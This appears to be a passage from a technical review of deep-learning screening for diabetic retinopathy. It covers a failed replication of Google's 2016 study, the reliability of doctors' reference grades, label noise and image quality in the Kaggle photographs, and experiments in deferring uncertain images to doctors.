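The replicators also guessed when to stop training. They stopped once ten passes through the photographs had failed to raise the tuning AUC by at least 0.01. That threshold is coarse for a network already above 0.9, so training might have ended while the network was still slowly improving.

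These are the final results beside Google's, with sensitivity before specificity at each operating point:

| | Gulshan and colleagues, 2016 | Voets and colleagues, 2018 | Voets and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EyePACS photographs** | | | |
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.94 | 0.951 |
| High-sensitivity point | 97.5% / 93.4% | 89.9% / 83.8% | 90.6% / 84.7% |
| High-specificity point | 90.3% / 98.1% | 83.4% / 90.1% | 83.6% / 92.0% |
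| **Messidor-2** | | | |
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.853 |
| High-sensitivity point | 96.1% / 93.9% | 73.7% / 69.7% | 81.8% / 71.2% |
| High-specificity point | 87.0% / 98.5% | 67.9% / 76.4% | 68.7% / 88.5% |

The EyePACS photographs in the first column differ from those in the other two. On Messidor-2, where the photographs are the same, the 2019 network at its high-sensitivity point missed 18% of referable cases and Google's missed 4%. The 2019 network also wrongly flagged 29% of the non-referable cases, compared with 6% for Google's.

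In the preprint, the team attributed the failure to an "insufficient level of detail in the method description". In the 2019 journal version, they gave more weight to the data, meaning the single grades and the different photographs, and reported explanations that Google's researchers had offered privately. They also corrected their account of Messidor-2. They had written in the preprint that they used the same data set as Google, but they had a different distribution of it, with one grade per patient instead of one per photograph.

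Voets and colleagues say the published hyperparameters considerably improved on their first attempt. But their preprint, which reported an AUC of 0.80, already used those settings, so the settings can't explain the later rise to 0.853. The same team, using the same network design and test photographs, got scores about 0.05 apart.

Both versions list four possible causes of the failure: differences in the data and grades, better tuning at Google, an error in the original study, and an error in the reproduction. The team could not tell which was responsible and didn't think their result invalidated Google's. Nobody outside Google could have determined the cause without the original photographs and program, but later studies and some of Google's own experiments narrow it down.

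### One grade or several

Grades are used both to train the network and to measure its performance, and errors in them affect the two differently. Gulshan and colleagues found that collecting more grades for each training photograph did not improve the network. They then measured the performance of a single trained network on the tuning photographs, first using all the available grades for each photograph, 4.5 on average, and then using only one. With one grade, the measured specificity at 97% sensitivity was 36% lower. Because the network had not changed, the whole drop came from the less reliable grades used to measure it.

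A few wrong grades can do this. Suppose a doctor has called 100 photographs referable, ten of them by mistake, and a perfect system flags the other 90. To reach 97% sensitivity against the doctor's grades, the system must also flag seven of the ten misgraded healthy eyes. Since these look like any other healthy eyes, its threshold has to drop until it flags about 70% of all healthy eyes, and its specificity falls to about 30%.

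The AUC suffers less. If a share f of the photographs graded referable are really healthy, a share g of those graded healthy are really referable, and the mistakes fall at random, a perfect system scores

AUC = 1 − (f + g) / 2

With f at 0.1 and g at zero, as in the example, the formula gives an AUC of 0.95. Real grading mistakes are mostly on borderline eyes, which a good system also gives middling scores, so the same number of mistakes would lower the AUC by less. Even so, an AUC of 0.95 against one person's grades may not be far from the best possible.

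Other teams' results on the Kaggle images fit this. In *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy*, Papadopoulos, Topouzis and Delopoulos (2021) reached 0.957 on the contest's test photographs with a system that examines the retina in small patches and learns which patches matter. In *A ResNet is All You Need?*, Castilla, Martínez and colleagues (2022) reached 0.951 and list two earlier systems at 0.944 and 0.946. The Norwegian team's 0.951 is similar, though the comparison is rough because they used their own sample of the photographs.

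Krause and colleagues rebuilt Google's 2016 model using the original training photographs and slightly different training settings. They tested it on 1,813 new EyePACS photographs that three retina specialists had graded. Its AUC for grade 2 or worse was 0.952 against the specialists' majority grade and 0.942 against the consensus they reached after discussion. The photographs had changed as well as the graders, so the drop from 0.99 can't be attributed to the graders alone. But the result suggests that on EyePACS photographs the reproduction came closer to Google's method than the gap between its AUC of 0.951 and Google's 0.991 implies.

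### Macular oedema

The Kaggle images have no grades for macular oedema, so the Norwegian network predicted only whether an eye had retinopathy of grade 2 or worse. Leaving out oedema hardly changes the difficulty of the task. When Gulshan and colleagues scored their network on retinopathy alone, its sensitivity on EyePACS-1 at the high-specificity operating point was 90.1%, against 90.3% with oedema included, and its specificity was 98.2%, against 98.1%. Google's researchers told the Norwegian team that training a network to make several predictions at once might help slightly.

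Oedema could have mattered more on Messidor-2, because the public grades for that set also count a microaneurysm within one disc diameter as a sign of oedema, which Google's did not. If the patient's label took this into account, an eye with only microaneurysms could be grade 1 and still count as referable. A network that had learned only the five-point scale would classify that eye as non-referable, which would be scored as an error.

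### Image quality

One of the Norwegian researchers, who is not an ophthalmologist, looked through all the Kaggle images and judged 19.9% of them ungradable. They reasoned that a network trained on such images might learn to rely on their flaws, but removing the ungradable images from training made no significant difference.

Bad photographs in the test set don't explain the shortfall either. Castilla and colleagues split the contest's test photographs by quality, using labels from two other teams. Their AUC on the worst photographs was 0.901 by one set of labels and 0.848 by the other. On the good photographs it was 0.947 and 0.948, about the same as on the whole set. On Messidor-2, where the Norwegian network did worst, Google's graders had found only three ungradable photographs.

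### Why Messidor-2 went so badly

An AUC of 0.853 is far below what others have achieved on Messidor-2, including teams that trained only on the Kaggle images. Rakhlin (2017) reached 0.97, with 99% sensitivity and 71% specificity, and Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 0.976. Pires, in *A data-driven approach to referable diabetic retinopathy detection*, scored 0.982 when grading whole patients. All of them trained on the same grades as the Norwegian network, with only one grade per image. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the failed reproduction as a sign that the quality of the grades is decisive. Their own score suggests that this isn't true of the training grades, though it may well be true of the grades used for testing.

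Google's researchers thought the most important cause was that the network had fitted too closely to the cameras and patients in the Kaggle images. They had seen differences in cameras and patients change the AUC by as much as 10%. This may have happened here, but the other three systems were trained on the same photographs and still did well on the French ones, so the training photographs alone can't be the cause.

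Small images don't fully explain the failed reproduction either. Krause and colleagues raised their rebuilt model's AUC, measured against the specialists' majority decision, from 0.952 to 0.978 by using images 779 pixels across instead of 299. But Google's original model scored 0.99 on Messidor-2 with 299-pixel images, and Castilla and colleagues cite another team that reached 0.977 on the same dataset with images of that size and fewer than 9,000 training photographs.

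The use of one grade per patient is a more plausible explanation. That grade was for the patient's worse eye, and the team seem to have applied it to both photographs, which would label a healthy eye referable whenever the other eye was diseased. Google's researchers also suggested this. If half of the referable patients had only one referable eye, a quarter of the referable labels would be wrong, and by the formula above a perfect grader of single eyes would score about 0.875. The real ceiling would be higher, since the better eye usually has some disease as well. Nobody has reported how many Messidor-2 patients had only one referable eye, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could be large.

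Even studies that assess Messidor-2 photograph by photograph don't always use the same reference grades. Gulshan and colleagues counted 254 referable photographs out of 1,745, and Castilla and colleagues counted 457 out of 1,744. Two teams' AUCs on Messidor-2 can therefore be compared only if both used the same grades.

The most likely remaining causes are the labels and the training recipe. The recipe must have contributed, because the team's AUC rose by 0.05 between the two versions of their study.

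### A plain network trained on public photographs

Castilla and colleagues suspected that researchers were crediting new designs for gains that came from careful training. They trained an unmodified ResNet-18, the smallest of a widely used family of networks, on 39,592 photographs from five public sets, 71% of them from the contest. The pictures were 512 pixels across and had the contest winner's colour correction, and during training they were randomly flipped, rotated and recoloured. The team used one network, whereas Google had averaged ten.

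| System | Training photographs | AUC, Kaggle test images | AUC, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voets and colleagues, 2019 | Kaggle images | 0.951 | 0.853 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021 | Kaggle images | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Castilla and colleagues, 2022 | Five public sets | 0.951 | 0.973 |

The network also scored 0.955 on 484 photographs from an Argentine eye clinic, taken with a camera not represented in the training set. Results this good evidently don't require private photographs or repeated grading of the training set. Castilla and colleagues credit the variety of their sources and the random alterations. Variety probably isn't the main reason for the Messidor-2 score, since Papadopoulos and colleagues did equally well there after training on the contest's photographs alone. Both teams used larger pictures than the Norwegian team and shared a style of colour correction that it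 didn't use, but neither study isolates what made the difference.

Castilla and colleagues used whichever answer their network gave the higher probability, rather than choosing an operating point. On the Kaggle test images, the network detected 73.2% of referable eyes, with a specificity of 97.9%. The Norwegian network had the same AUC on those images and detected 90.6% at its high-sensitivity point. A clinic that used the plain network unchanged would have failed to refer more than a quarter of the referable eyes.

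A carefully chosen threshold helps only if it still works on new photographs. At their high-sensitivity thresholds, Google's network caught 97.5% of referable cases on EyePACS-1 and 96.1% on Messidor-2, while the Norwegian network caught 90.6% on the Kaggle images and 81.8% on Messidor-2. The per-patient grades may account for some of the Norwegian network's drop.

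## How far the grades can be trusted

Every accuracy figure for these networks compares their answers with grades that people gave to the same photographs, and people grade inconsistently. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two of the experts grading for Google gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. An expert who looked at the same photograph again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Krause and colleagues, also at Google, studied how much the method of combining the doctors' opinions matters.

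### One grader, a vote or a discussion

The reference standard that takes the least work is one person's grade, as in the Kaggle images, and it includes every mistake that person makes. Google's 2016 test sets used a majority vote, which removes occasional slips but not a mistake that most doctors make, such as overlooking a faint microaneurysm. Adjudication takes the most work, because doctors first grade alone and then discuss the photographs they disagree on until they all accept one grade.

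Krause and colleagues compared the three on 1,813 gradable photographs from EyePACS clinics. Three retina specialists graded each one alone, then discussed every photograph on which they differed. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same photographs. By the agreed grades, 210 photographs were at grade 2 or worse. Measured against those grades, the doctors did as follows:

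| Grader | Referable photographs missed | Other photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 25.4% | 0.9% |
| Retina specialist B | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| Retina specialist C | 17.9% | 0.7% |
| Vote of the three specialists | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 24.8% | 0.9% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 25.1% | 2.1% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 23.6% | 2.5% |
| Vote of the three ophthalmologists | 16.2% | 1.9% |

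Working alone, most of these doctors missed about a quarter of the referable disease, and they rarely raised a false alarm. None of the six would have met England's 85% sensitivity standard for graders. That comparison is rough, because England doesn't refer eyes at the mildest end of grade 2, where many of the misses probably were.

The true miss rates may be higher still. The specialists' own first grades helped determine the agreed grades, which makes the specialists look more accurate. The panel also discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so any lesion that all three had missed went uncorrected.

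Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. This would be expected if doctors' mistakes are mostly missed lesions, since a microaneurysm is hard to deny once a colleague has pointed it out. But a cautious panel might also agree on a few lesions that aren't there, and the study had no other kind of eye examination to detect such mistakes.

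The grading method also helps to explain why studies count such different numbers of referable photographs in Messidor-2. Google's count of 254 came from a vote. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the later count of 457 comes from agreed grades published by Krause and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from the 2016 network's sensitivity of 96% on this set how many of the 457 it would have caught.

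### The signs behind the disagreements

A retina specialist went through the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the agreed grade and noted the likely reason for each:

| Reason | Photographs | Agreed grade was higher | Agreed grade was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Lesion or mark from the camera | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
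| How extensive the lesions were | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms were the most common reason the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the agreed grade. They usually did little harm, because they mostly separate grade 0 from grade 1 and neither leads to referral. About a third of disagreements crossed the line between grades 1 and 2. The main reason for grading too high was marks from dust and flaws in the camera lens. These recurred from picture to picture, which is also how De Fauw recognised them during the Kaggle contest. The most extreme disagreement, between a vote of grade 4 and an agreed grade of 0, was over whether the eye had scars from laser treatment.

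Some disagreements came from the definitions. The specialists found that the written scale doesn't settle, for instance, whether a single photograph centred on the macula and full of haemorrhages is moderate or severe. They agreed on more precise rules, and each said afterwards that this precision went beyond everyday clinical practice. A system that matches the agreed grades therefore meets a stricter standard than the one normally applied to patients. A different panel might have set different boundaries between grades, and Krause and colleagues recommend comparing panels.

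### What a few agreed grades did for the network

Krause and colleagues got agreed grades for only 3,737 of the 1.67 million photographs in their development set, or 0.22%. They used these photographs as the tuning set, to choose settings such as the image size and the network design, and not to adjust the network's weights. Most of the training photographs had only the routine grades from EyePACS.

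The rebuilt 2016 model had an AUC of 0.942 for detecting grade 2 or worse, measured against the agreed grades of the 1,813 test photographs. Larger images raised the AUC to 0.960, and the final model reached 0.986. At its operating point, the final model missed 6 of the 210 referable photographs and wrongly flagged 123 of the other 1,603. It missed far fewer than any of the doctors did but raised many more false alarms.

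Krause and colleagues credit the small set of agreed grades with a substantial improvement. But the final model also had more training photographs and a newer network design, and they did not report a version tuned on ordinary grades for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the agreed grades.

Their experiment on image size is better evidence. For detecting any retinopathy, larger images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored the network against the agreed grades, but by less than 0.01 when they scored it against the specialists' vote. The gain was probably smaller because the specialists had voted many eyes with faint microaneurysms healthy, so a network that learned to find them was marked wrong. A team with only the votes might have decided that larger images weren't worth the computing time.

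The work became part of a product. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Indigenous Australians, tested a later version that carries the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European Union product law.

### How a faulty grade distorts a score

Errors in the reference grades can lower a good system's score and give a bad system a perfect one. Suppose 1,000 eyes include 100 with referable disease, and the reference standard is a single doctor who errs about as often as those in Krause and colleagues' study. The doctor catches 75 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, and so labels 84 eyes referable and 916 not referable. A system that matched every label would score perfectly but miss 25 of the 100 eyes with referable disease.

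A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 diseased eyes. Only 75 of them are among the doctor's 84, so its measured sensitivity is 75/84, or 89%. The other 25 count as false alarms, so its measured specificity is 891/916, or 97%. Two other graders make a useful comparison:

| Grader | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 100% | 89% | 97% |
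| Network that copies the doctor's mistakes | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Second doctor, equally skilled, with unrelated mistakes | 75% | 99% | 67% | 97% |

The copying network fails to refer a quarter of the patients who need a specialist, yet it gets a perfect score. It also scores much higher than the second doctor, although the two are equally good. Real doctors tend to overlook the same faint signs, so the gap would be smaller in practice. News outlets reported in 2015 that the winning Kaggle software agreed with a doctor better than another doctor did. That is still weak evidence that the software was better at finding disease, because it was trained on grades from the same source as the test grades.

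Kappa has a similar ceiling. It is the same whichever of two graders is the reference, so a specialist's kappa against the agreed grades is also the kappa a flawless system would get against that specialist alone. Krause and colleagues' three specialists had kappas of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.91. Graham won the Kaggle contest with 0.85. Kappa depends on the mix of grades and the quality of the photographs, so these figures don't prove that the contestants had reached the limit, but nobody can rule it out from the contest's own grades.

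Whether a network copies mistakes in its training labels depends on the kind of mistake. Guan and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits after changing half of the training labels to a wrong digit. Its error rate rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%, and to 8.23% when 80% of the labels were wrong. The network could still learn the right answers because the wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit remained the most common label for any given shape.

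Doctors' grading mistakes aren't purely random. Guan and colleagues gave their retinopathy network a separate output for each of 31 doctors and trained each output to predict that doctor's grades. Averaging the 31 predictions, with more weight on the more reliable doctors, gave better results than training on the doctors' average opinion. Modelling each doctor separately would have helped little if the doctors had differed only by chance.

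Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared random labelling errors with errors between easily confused images, using microscope images of bowel tissue. With half of the labels scrambled at random, an ordinary network reached 93.8% accuracy at its best, but it reached 76.6% when the same share of errors was placed where images are easily confused. Mistaking dust for a microaneurysm in a retinal photograph is an error of this second kind.

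When training ran to the end, accuracy with the randomly scrambled labels fell to 52.3%, because the network had begun to memorise the wrong labels. *QMix* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that networks learn correctly labelled images first and memorise clear but mislabelled images last. Stopping training at the right moment helps, but choosing that moment requires trustworthy grades, which is another use for a small set of images with agreed grades.

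### Wrong grades in the Kaggle images

Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, put the share of wrong labels in the Kaggle images at 30–40%, without explaining how anyone arrived at it. They also had more than ten ophthalmologists relabel the images for 17 eye diseases, and released the result as Kaggle DR+. These are the old and new grades for a selection of nearly 20,000 photographs:

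| Grade | Contest | New majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 8,001 | 11,739 |
| 1, mild | 2,978 | 1,068 |
| 2, moderate | 6,866 | 3,359 |
| 3, severe | 1,142 | 429 |
| 4, proliferative | 888 | 190 |
| A different eye disease | – | 3,036 |

Of these eyes, 11,874 had retinopathy according to the contest's grades and 5,046 according to the new ones. At least 6,800 photographs, about a third of the selection, must therefore have lost the diagnosis. That third measures disagreement between the two sets of grades, and some of the original grades may have been right, so it doesn't confirm the 30–40% figure.

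Ju and colleagues kept only photographs with a single diagnosis, so they did not count eyes with both retinopathy and another condition. The new graders voted without discussion, and voting misses faint signs. The original graders may also have seen more photographs. Krause and colleagues describe EyePACS graders giving each eye one grade after viewing three photographs of it, while the contest released only one photograph per eye. If the contest's grades were assigned this way, some of them are based on lesions outside the released photograph, so a grade that is correct for the patient can be wrong for the photograph.

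One of Ju and colleagues' examples shows how uncertain the new labels can be. The contest had graded the eye 4, meaning proliferative retinopathy. One of the two new graders also found proliferative retinopathy, along with a hole in the macula. The other did not, and the final label was "others".

Networks trained on the new votes did somewhat better than networks trained on the contest's grades. On 1,152 checked photographs, precision (the share of predictions of a grade that were correct), averaged across the grades, rose from 45% to 61%, but recall (the share of a grade's photographs that were correctly identified) rose only from 46% to 49%. The checked photographs came from the same relabelling project, so part of the gain may reflect the networks learning the new graders' habits.

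*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) tested a way to find wrong labels by tracking how a network's error on each photograph changes during training. Its test set included Kaggle images that a group of physicians had relabelled. The method had trouble finding healthy eyes wrongly labelled as referable when water spots, reflections or lens stains made them look diseased.

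Software that corrects for bad labels cannot yet replace better grades. Ma and colleagues tested ten such methods on datasets that included Kaggle DR+ and found that performance fell substantially when the labels had real clinical errors. According to two reviews cited in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), rare categories suffer most when a network memorises wrong labels. In the Kaggle images, these are grades 3 and 4.

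### Photographs too poor to grade

Every Kaggle image has a grade, including those that show almost nothing. The usual estimate, that 25% are ungradable, goes back to Rakhlin (2017), who wrote in *Diabetic Retinopathy detection through integration of Deep Learning classification framework* that the quality "was estimated as 75% gradable" but gave no method. Later papers repeated the figure. In a manual check that followed the instructions Google had given its graders, Voets and colleagues rejected 19.9%.

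The gap amounts to about 4,500 photographs. There is no method behind the 25%, so the gap can't be explained for certain, but since quality varies by degrees, the two judgements most likely drew the line in different places. In *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (2019), Fu, Wang and colleagues had two experts sort Kaggle images into good, usable and reject, and kept the 28,792 on which the label was clear. The experts rejected 19% of these, and 42% in all were less than good. They also rejected photographs that showed retinopathy but not the optic disc, because they wanted images that could be used for glaucoma and other diseases too.

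The poorer photographs came from sicker eyes, according to the contest's grades:

| Quality | Photographs | Grade 2 or worse | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16,817 | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Usable | 6,435 | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Reject | 5,540 | 27.8% | 6.4% |

Disease itself can make a photograph ungradable, for example when blood leaks into the gel that fills the eye. Leaving out ungradable images removes some of the patients who most need a specialist. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the Norwegian team's quality labels, and their counts imply that dropping a fifth of the photographs removed 28% of those at grade 4. A system's score on gradable images is little guide to the safety of these patients, which depends on what the clinic does when the software cannot grade a photograph.

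Two-thirds of the photographs that Fu and colleagues' experts rejected have grade 0. When a photograph is blurred, grade 0 may mean only that the clinician saw nothing wrong. A network trained on such examples could learn to grade blurred photographs as healthy, which is the opposite of what a clinic needs. Hou and colleagues argue that these photographs fit none of the five grades and need their own category.

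### What the photographs come without

Apart from the grade, the contest's files give only a patient number and whether the eye is left or right, with no age, sex or ethnicity. EyePACS had some of this information. Krause and colleagues report that the people in their development set had an average age of 53.5 and that 61% of those whose sex was known were women. The Kaggle release left these details out, presumably to protect privacy.

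Without these details, nobody can check whether a network misses more disease in some patients than in others. Suppose three-quarters of the people with referable disease belong to a group in which the network catches 95% of cases, and the rest to a group in which it catches 75%. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, which looks fine, but it misses one in four cases in the smaller group. Rudnicka and colleagues could look for such gaps when they compared commercial systems in London because the patients' records included ethnicity.

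The same problem affects deferral, where a system passes doubtful images to a person. Older people more often have cataracts, which make photographs hazy, so a system may defer their images much more often. This might be good care, or it might only make them wait longer, and researchers can't measure how often it happens on the Kaggle images.

The release also lacks the name of the clinic, which would have allowed the network to be tested on clinics left out of its training. It lacks any record of the patient's eyesight too, which would help in judging macular oedema. A Colombian retina specialist has since graded 3,209 of the images for oedema, as *A deep learning model for classification of diabetic retinopathy* (2021) describes.

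The dataset also has no record of what happened to the patients afterwards, so even with perfect grades it could not be used to find out whether a system would have caught the people who went on to lose their sight.

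## Passing uncertain images to a doctor: the first experiments

Passing uncertain images to a doctor is safe only if the software can identify the photographs it would grade wrongly before anyone has checked its answers. From 2017, several teams tried to give their networks this ability, most using the Kaggle images.

### How deferral by uncertainty works

A network gives each photograph a probability of referable disease and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers rank the photographs by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as if a doctor were going to grade them, and score the network on the rest. They repeat this at several deferral rates, meaning the share of photographs set aside. If the uncertainty measure is useful, the score rises with the deferral rate. Setting photographs aside at random should leave the score about the same, so it serves as a control.

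Every photograph in such an experiment already has a grade, so the experiment is easy to run on tens of thousands of images. But it tests only the software's part of the arrangement, because no doctor reviews the difficult photographs.

### Entropy and the two sources of doubt

The usual measure of doubt is predictive entropy. For a yes-or-no question it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

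where p is the probability of referable disease. With more than two possible answers, the formula adds up −p log₂ p over all of them. Entropy is 0 when the network gives a probability of 0 or 1. It is 0.08 bits at 0.99, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 1 bit, the maximum, at 0.5.

A network can give a probability of 0.5 for two reasons. The photograph may be ambiguous, because it is blurred or because a red spot could be either a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and more training wouldn't help. Alternatively, the network may have trained on too few similar photographs, so that several versions of it would fit the training data equally well but give different answers for this photograph. This is called epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about the model.

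Telling them apart takes several predictions for the same photograph. If p₁ to p_S are the predictions and p̄ is their average, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_s) + [ H(p̄) − average of H(p_s) ]

The first part is the noise in the data. The part in square brackets, which statisticians call mutual information, is the doubt about the model. Here are two invented photographs with five predictions each:

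| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noise in the data | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Doubt about the model | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |

The two photographs have the same total entropy, so both would go to the doctor. A system that ranked photographs by uncertainty about the model alone would grade photograph B itself and get such photographs wrong half the time. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty still helps in deciding what to do next, because more training photographs might resolve the uncertainty about A, while B probably needs a better picture or another kind of test.

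### Where the several predictions come from

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The network processes the same photograph many times, each time with different units switched off, and the average of the outputs becomes the prediction. The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

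Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who proposed Monte Carlo dropout, showed that it approximates a Bayesian calculation. The full calculation would average the predictions of every possible set of weights, giving more influence to those that fit the training data better, but it is far too large to carry out for a modern network. Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation and works on any network already trained with dropout. However, every pass uses the same trained weights, so the predictions may agree more than they should.

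Deep ensembles avoid this by training several networks separately from different random starting weights. Their drawback is that five networks take five times as much training as one. Google's 2016 system already averaged the predictions of ten networks, but a deep ensemble also uses how much the predictions differ.

A network can also learn to output a measure of its uncertainty directly. In *DR|GRADUATE*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the Kaggle images to estimate a grade and spread probabilities over the five grades in a bell curve around that estimate, with a wider curve indicating more uncertainty. During training, a wider curve reduces the penalty for a wrong grade but adds a penalty of its own, so the network learns to widen the curve mainly for hard photographs. The network agreed more with human graders when the curve was narrow, and it generally gave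 wider curves to photographs of poor quality.

### Two tests on the Kaggle images

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, started from the weights of De Fauw's network, which placed fifth in the contest, and added dropout after every convolutional layer. They trained one version to detect any retinopathy and another to detect grade 2 or worse, using 80% of the contest's training photographs and keeping the rest to choose the final weights. They ran every test photograph through the network 100 times, which took less than a fifth of a second per photograph, and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the 100 outputs. By this measure photograph B above has zero uncertainty, though in practice entropy gave them similar results.

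They also applied the method to De Fauw's original network. These are the AUCs on the photographs that remained after deferral:

| Network | Task | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred | 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues' | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Leibig and colleagues' | Grade 2 or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| De Fauw's | Any retinopathy | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
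| De Fauw's | Grade 2 or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

Every score rose as the network deferred more of its most uncertain photographs to a doctor, but not when it deferred photographs at random. Accuracy in detecting any retinopathy was about 87% with random deferral and 90% when the most uncertain fifth of the photographs went to the doctor. The gains were modest. For grade 2 or worse, the new network had to defer 20% of photographs to match the score of 0.947 that De Fauw's network, which uses photographs of both eyes, reached without deferring any.

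Leibig and colleagues report that their networks met England's standard for human graders after deferring 0% to 20% of the photographs, depending on the network and the task. Human graders have to meet the standard on whole test sets, including difficult cases, so a network that has deferred its hardest photographs is tested on an easier set.

The most uncertain photographs were mainly those next to the threshold, which were grades 1 and 2 when the task was to find grade 2 or worse. They also came disproportionately from patients with one eye on each side of the threshold. At one setting, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the deferred photographs and about 8% of the others, although the network examined each eye separately. A clinic would presumably want a grader to see these patients. It would also have to measure the workload in patients rather than eyes. If uncertain eyes were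 scattered at random, deferring 20% of eyes would send 36% of patients to a grader (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The real figure would be lower because a patient's two eyes tend to be alike.

Photographs can also be chosen for deferral using a network's ordinary output, from a single pass without dropout, but this gave mixed results. For detecting any retinopathy, Leibig and colleagues found that deferring the photographs with outputs nearest 0.5 was worse than deferring at random, up to a deferral rate of about 30%. The ordinary output did work with De Fauw's original network.

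Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned the experiment into a public benchmark, so that anyone inventing a new measure of doubt could test it on the same task. They used the contest's training and test sets and asked only whether an eye was at grade 2 or worse. For each method they trained nine networks of about 2.5 million weights from random starting points, and they ranked photographs by predictive entropy. The table gives AUC before accuracy:

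| Method | No deferral | 30% deferred | 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 0.820 / 84.2% | 0.820 / 84.3% | 0.818 / 84.8% |
| Ordinary output of one network | 0.820 / 84.2% | 0.823 / 84.9% | 0.849 / 86.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.821 / 84.5% | 0.852 / 87.1% | 0.878 / 91.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.818 / 84.6% | 0.849 / 86.1% | 0.872 / 89.9% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.825 / 85.3% | 0.854 / 88.1% | 0.881 / 92.4% |

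Here the ordinary output did slightly better than chance, and repeated predictions did clearly better than the ordinary output. Most of the differences between the last three rows are within the margin of error, about one percentage point for each figure.

The accuracy figures make the system seem better than it is, because calling every eye non-referable would be correct 80.8% of the time. Deferral also changes the mix of photographs. If most of the diseased eyes are deferred as doubtful, accuracy on the rest can rise simply because nearly all of them are healthy, even if the network misses most of the diseased eyes that remain.

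These networks were also weak to begin with. Even after deferring half of the photographs, the best method had an AUC of 0.881, lower than the 0.927 that Leibig and colleagues' network reached without deferring any. The measures of doubt may not explain this difference, because Leibig and colleagues started from a network that had already done well in the contest. A better network would probably have saved doctors more time than a better measure of doubt. Filos and colleagues also tested their methods on photographs from India, and the scores were lower.

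The same techniques are still in use. The network in *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* uses Monte Carlo dropout and was trained on the APTOS and DDR photographs. Its accuracy was 97.68%.

### Predicting where doctors will disagree

Another approach ignores the network's own doubt and asks which photographs doctors would grade differently. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, had retinal photographs that several doctors had graded independently. In more than 20% of them the doctors differed over whether the eye was referable. For each photograph with at least two grades, the team calculated the chance that two grades drawn at random from those it had received would differ:

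disagreement = 1 − Σ (share of doctors giving each grade)²

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 from three doctors would give a disagreement score of 1 − (1/9 + 4/9), or 0.44. The team labelled photographs as having high or low disagreement and trained a network to predict the label directly from the image. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the doctors' grades and estimated disagreement from its probabilities.

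The direct method did slightly better. Its AUC for spotting high disagreement was 0.781, against 0.766 for the improved version of the classifier and 0.734 for the basic one. On a smaller set of photographs that a panel had graded by discussion, Raghu and colleagues tested whether the methods could predict when the doctors' majority grade would differ from the panel's. The best version of the direct method had an AUC of 0.810, and the best version of the classifier 0.790. The direct method ranked photographs by difficulty about as well as five doctors' grades per photograph would, and the classifier about as well as four.

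The team also proved that the classifier's estimate of disagreement is biased when doctors have information about a patient that the photograph doesn't show. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients produce identical photographs. Doctors who have read the records all call the first group referable and the second healthy, so they never disagree. A classifier given only the photographs learns that half of them are referable and predicts a disagreement of 0.5. A network trained directly on disagreement correctly predicts 0.

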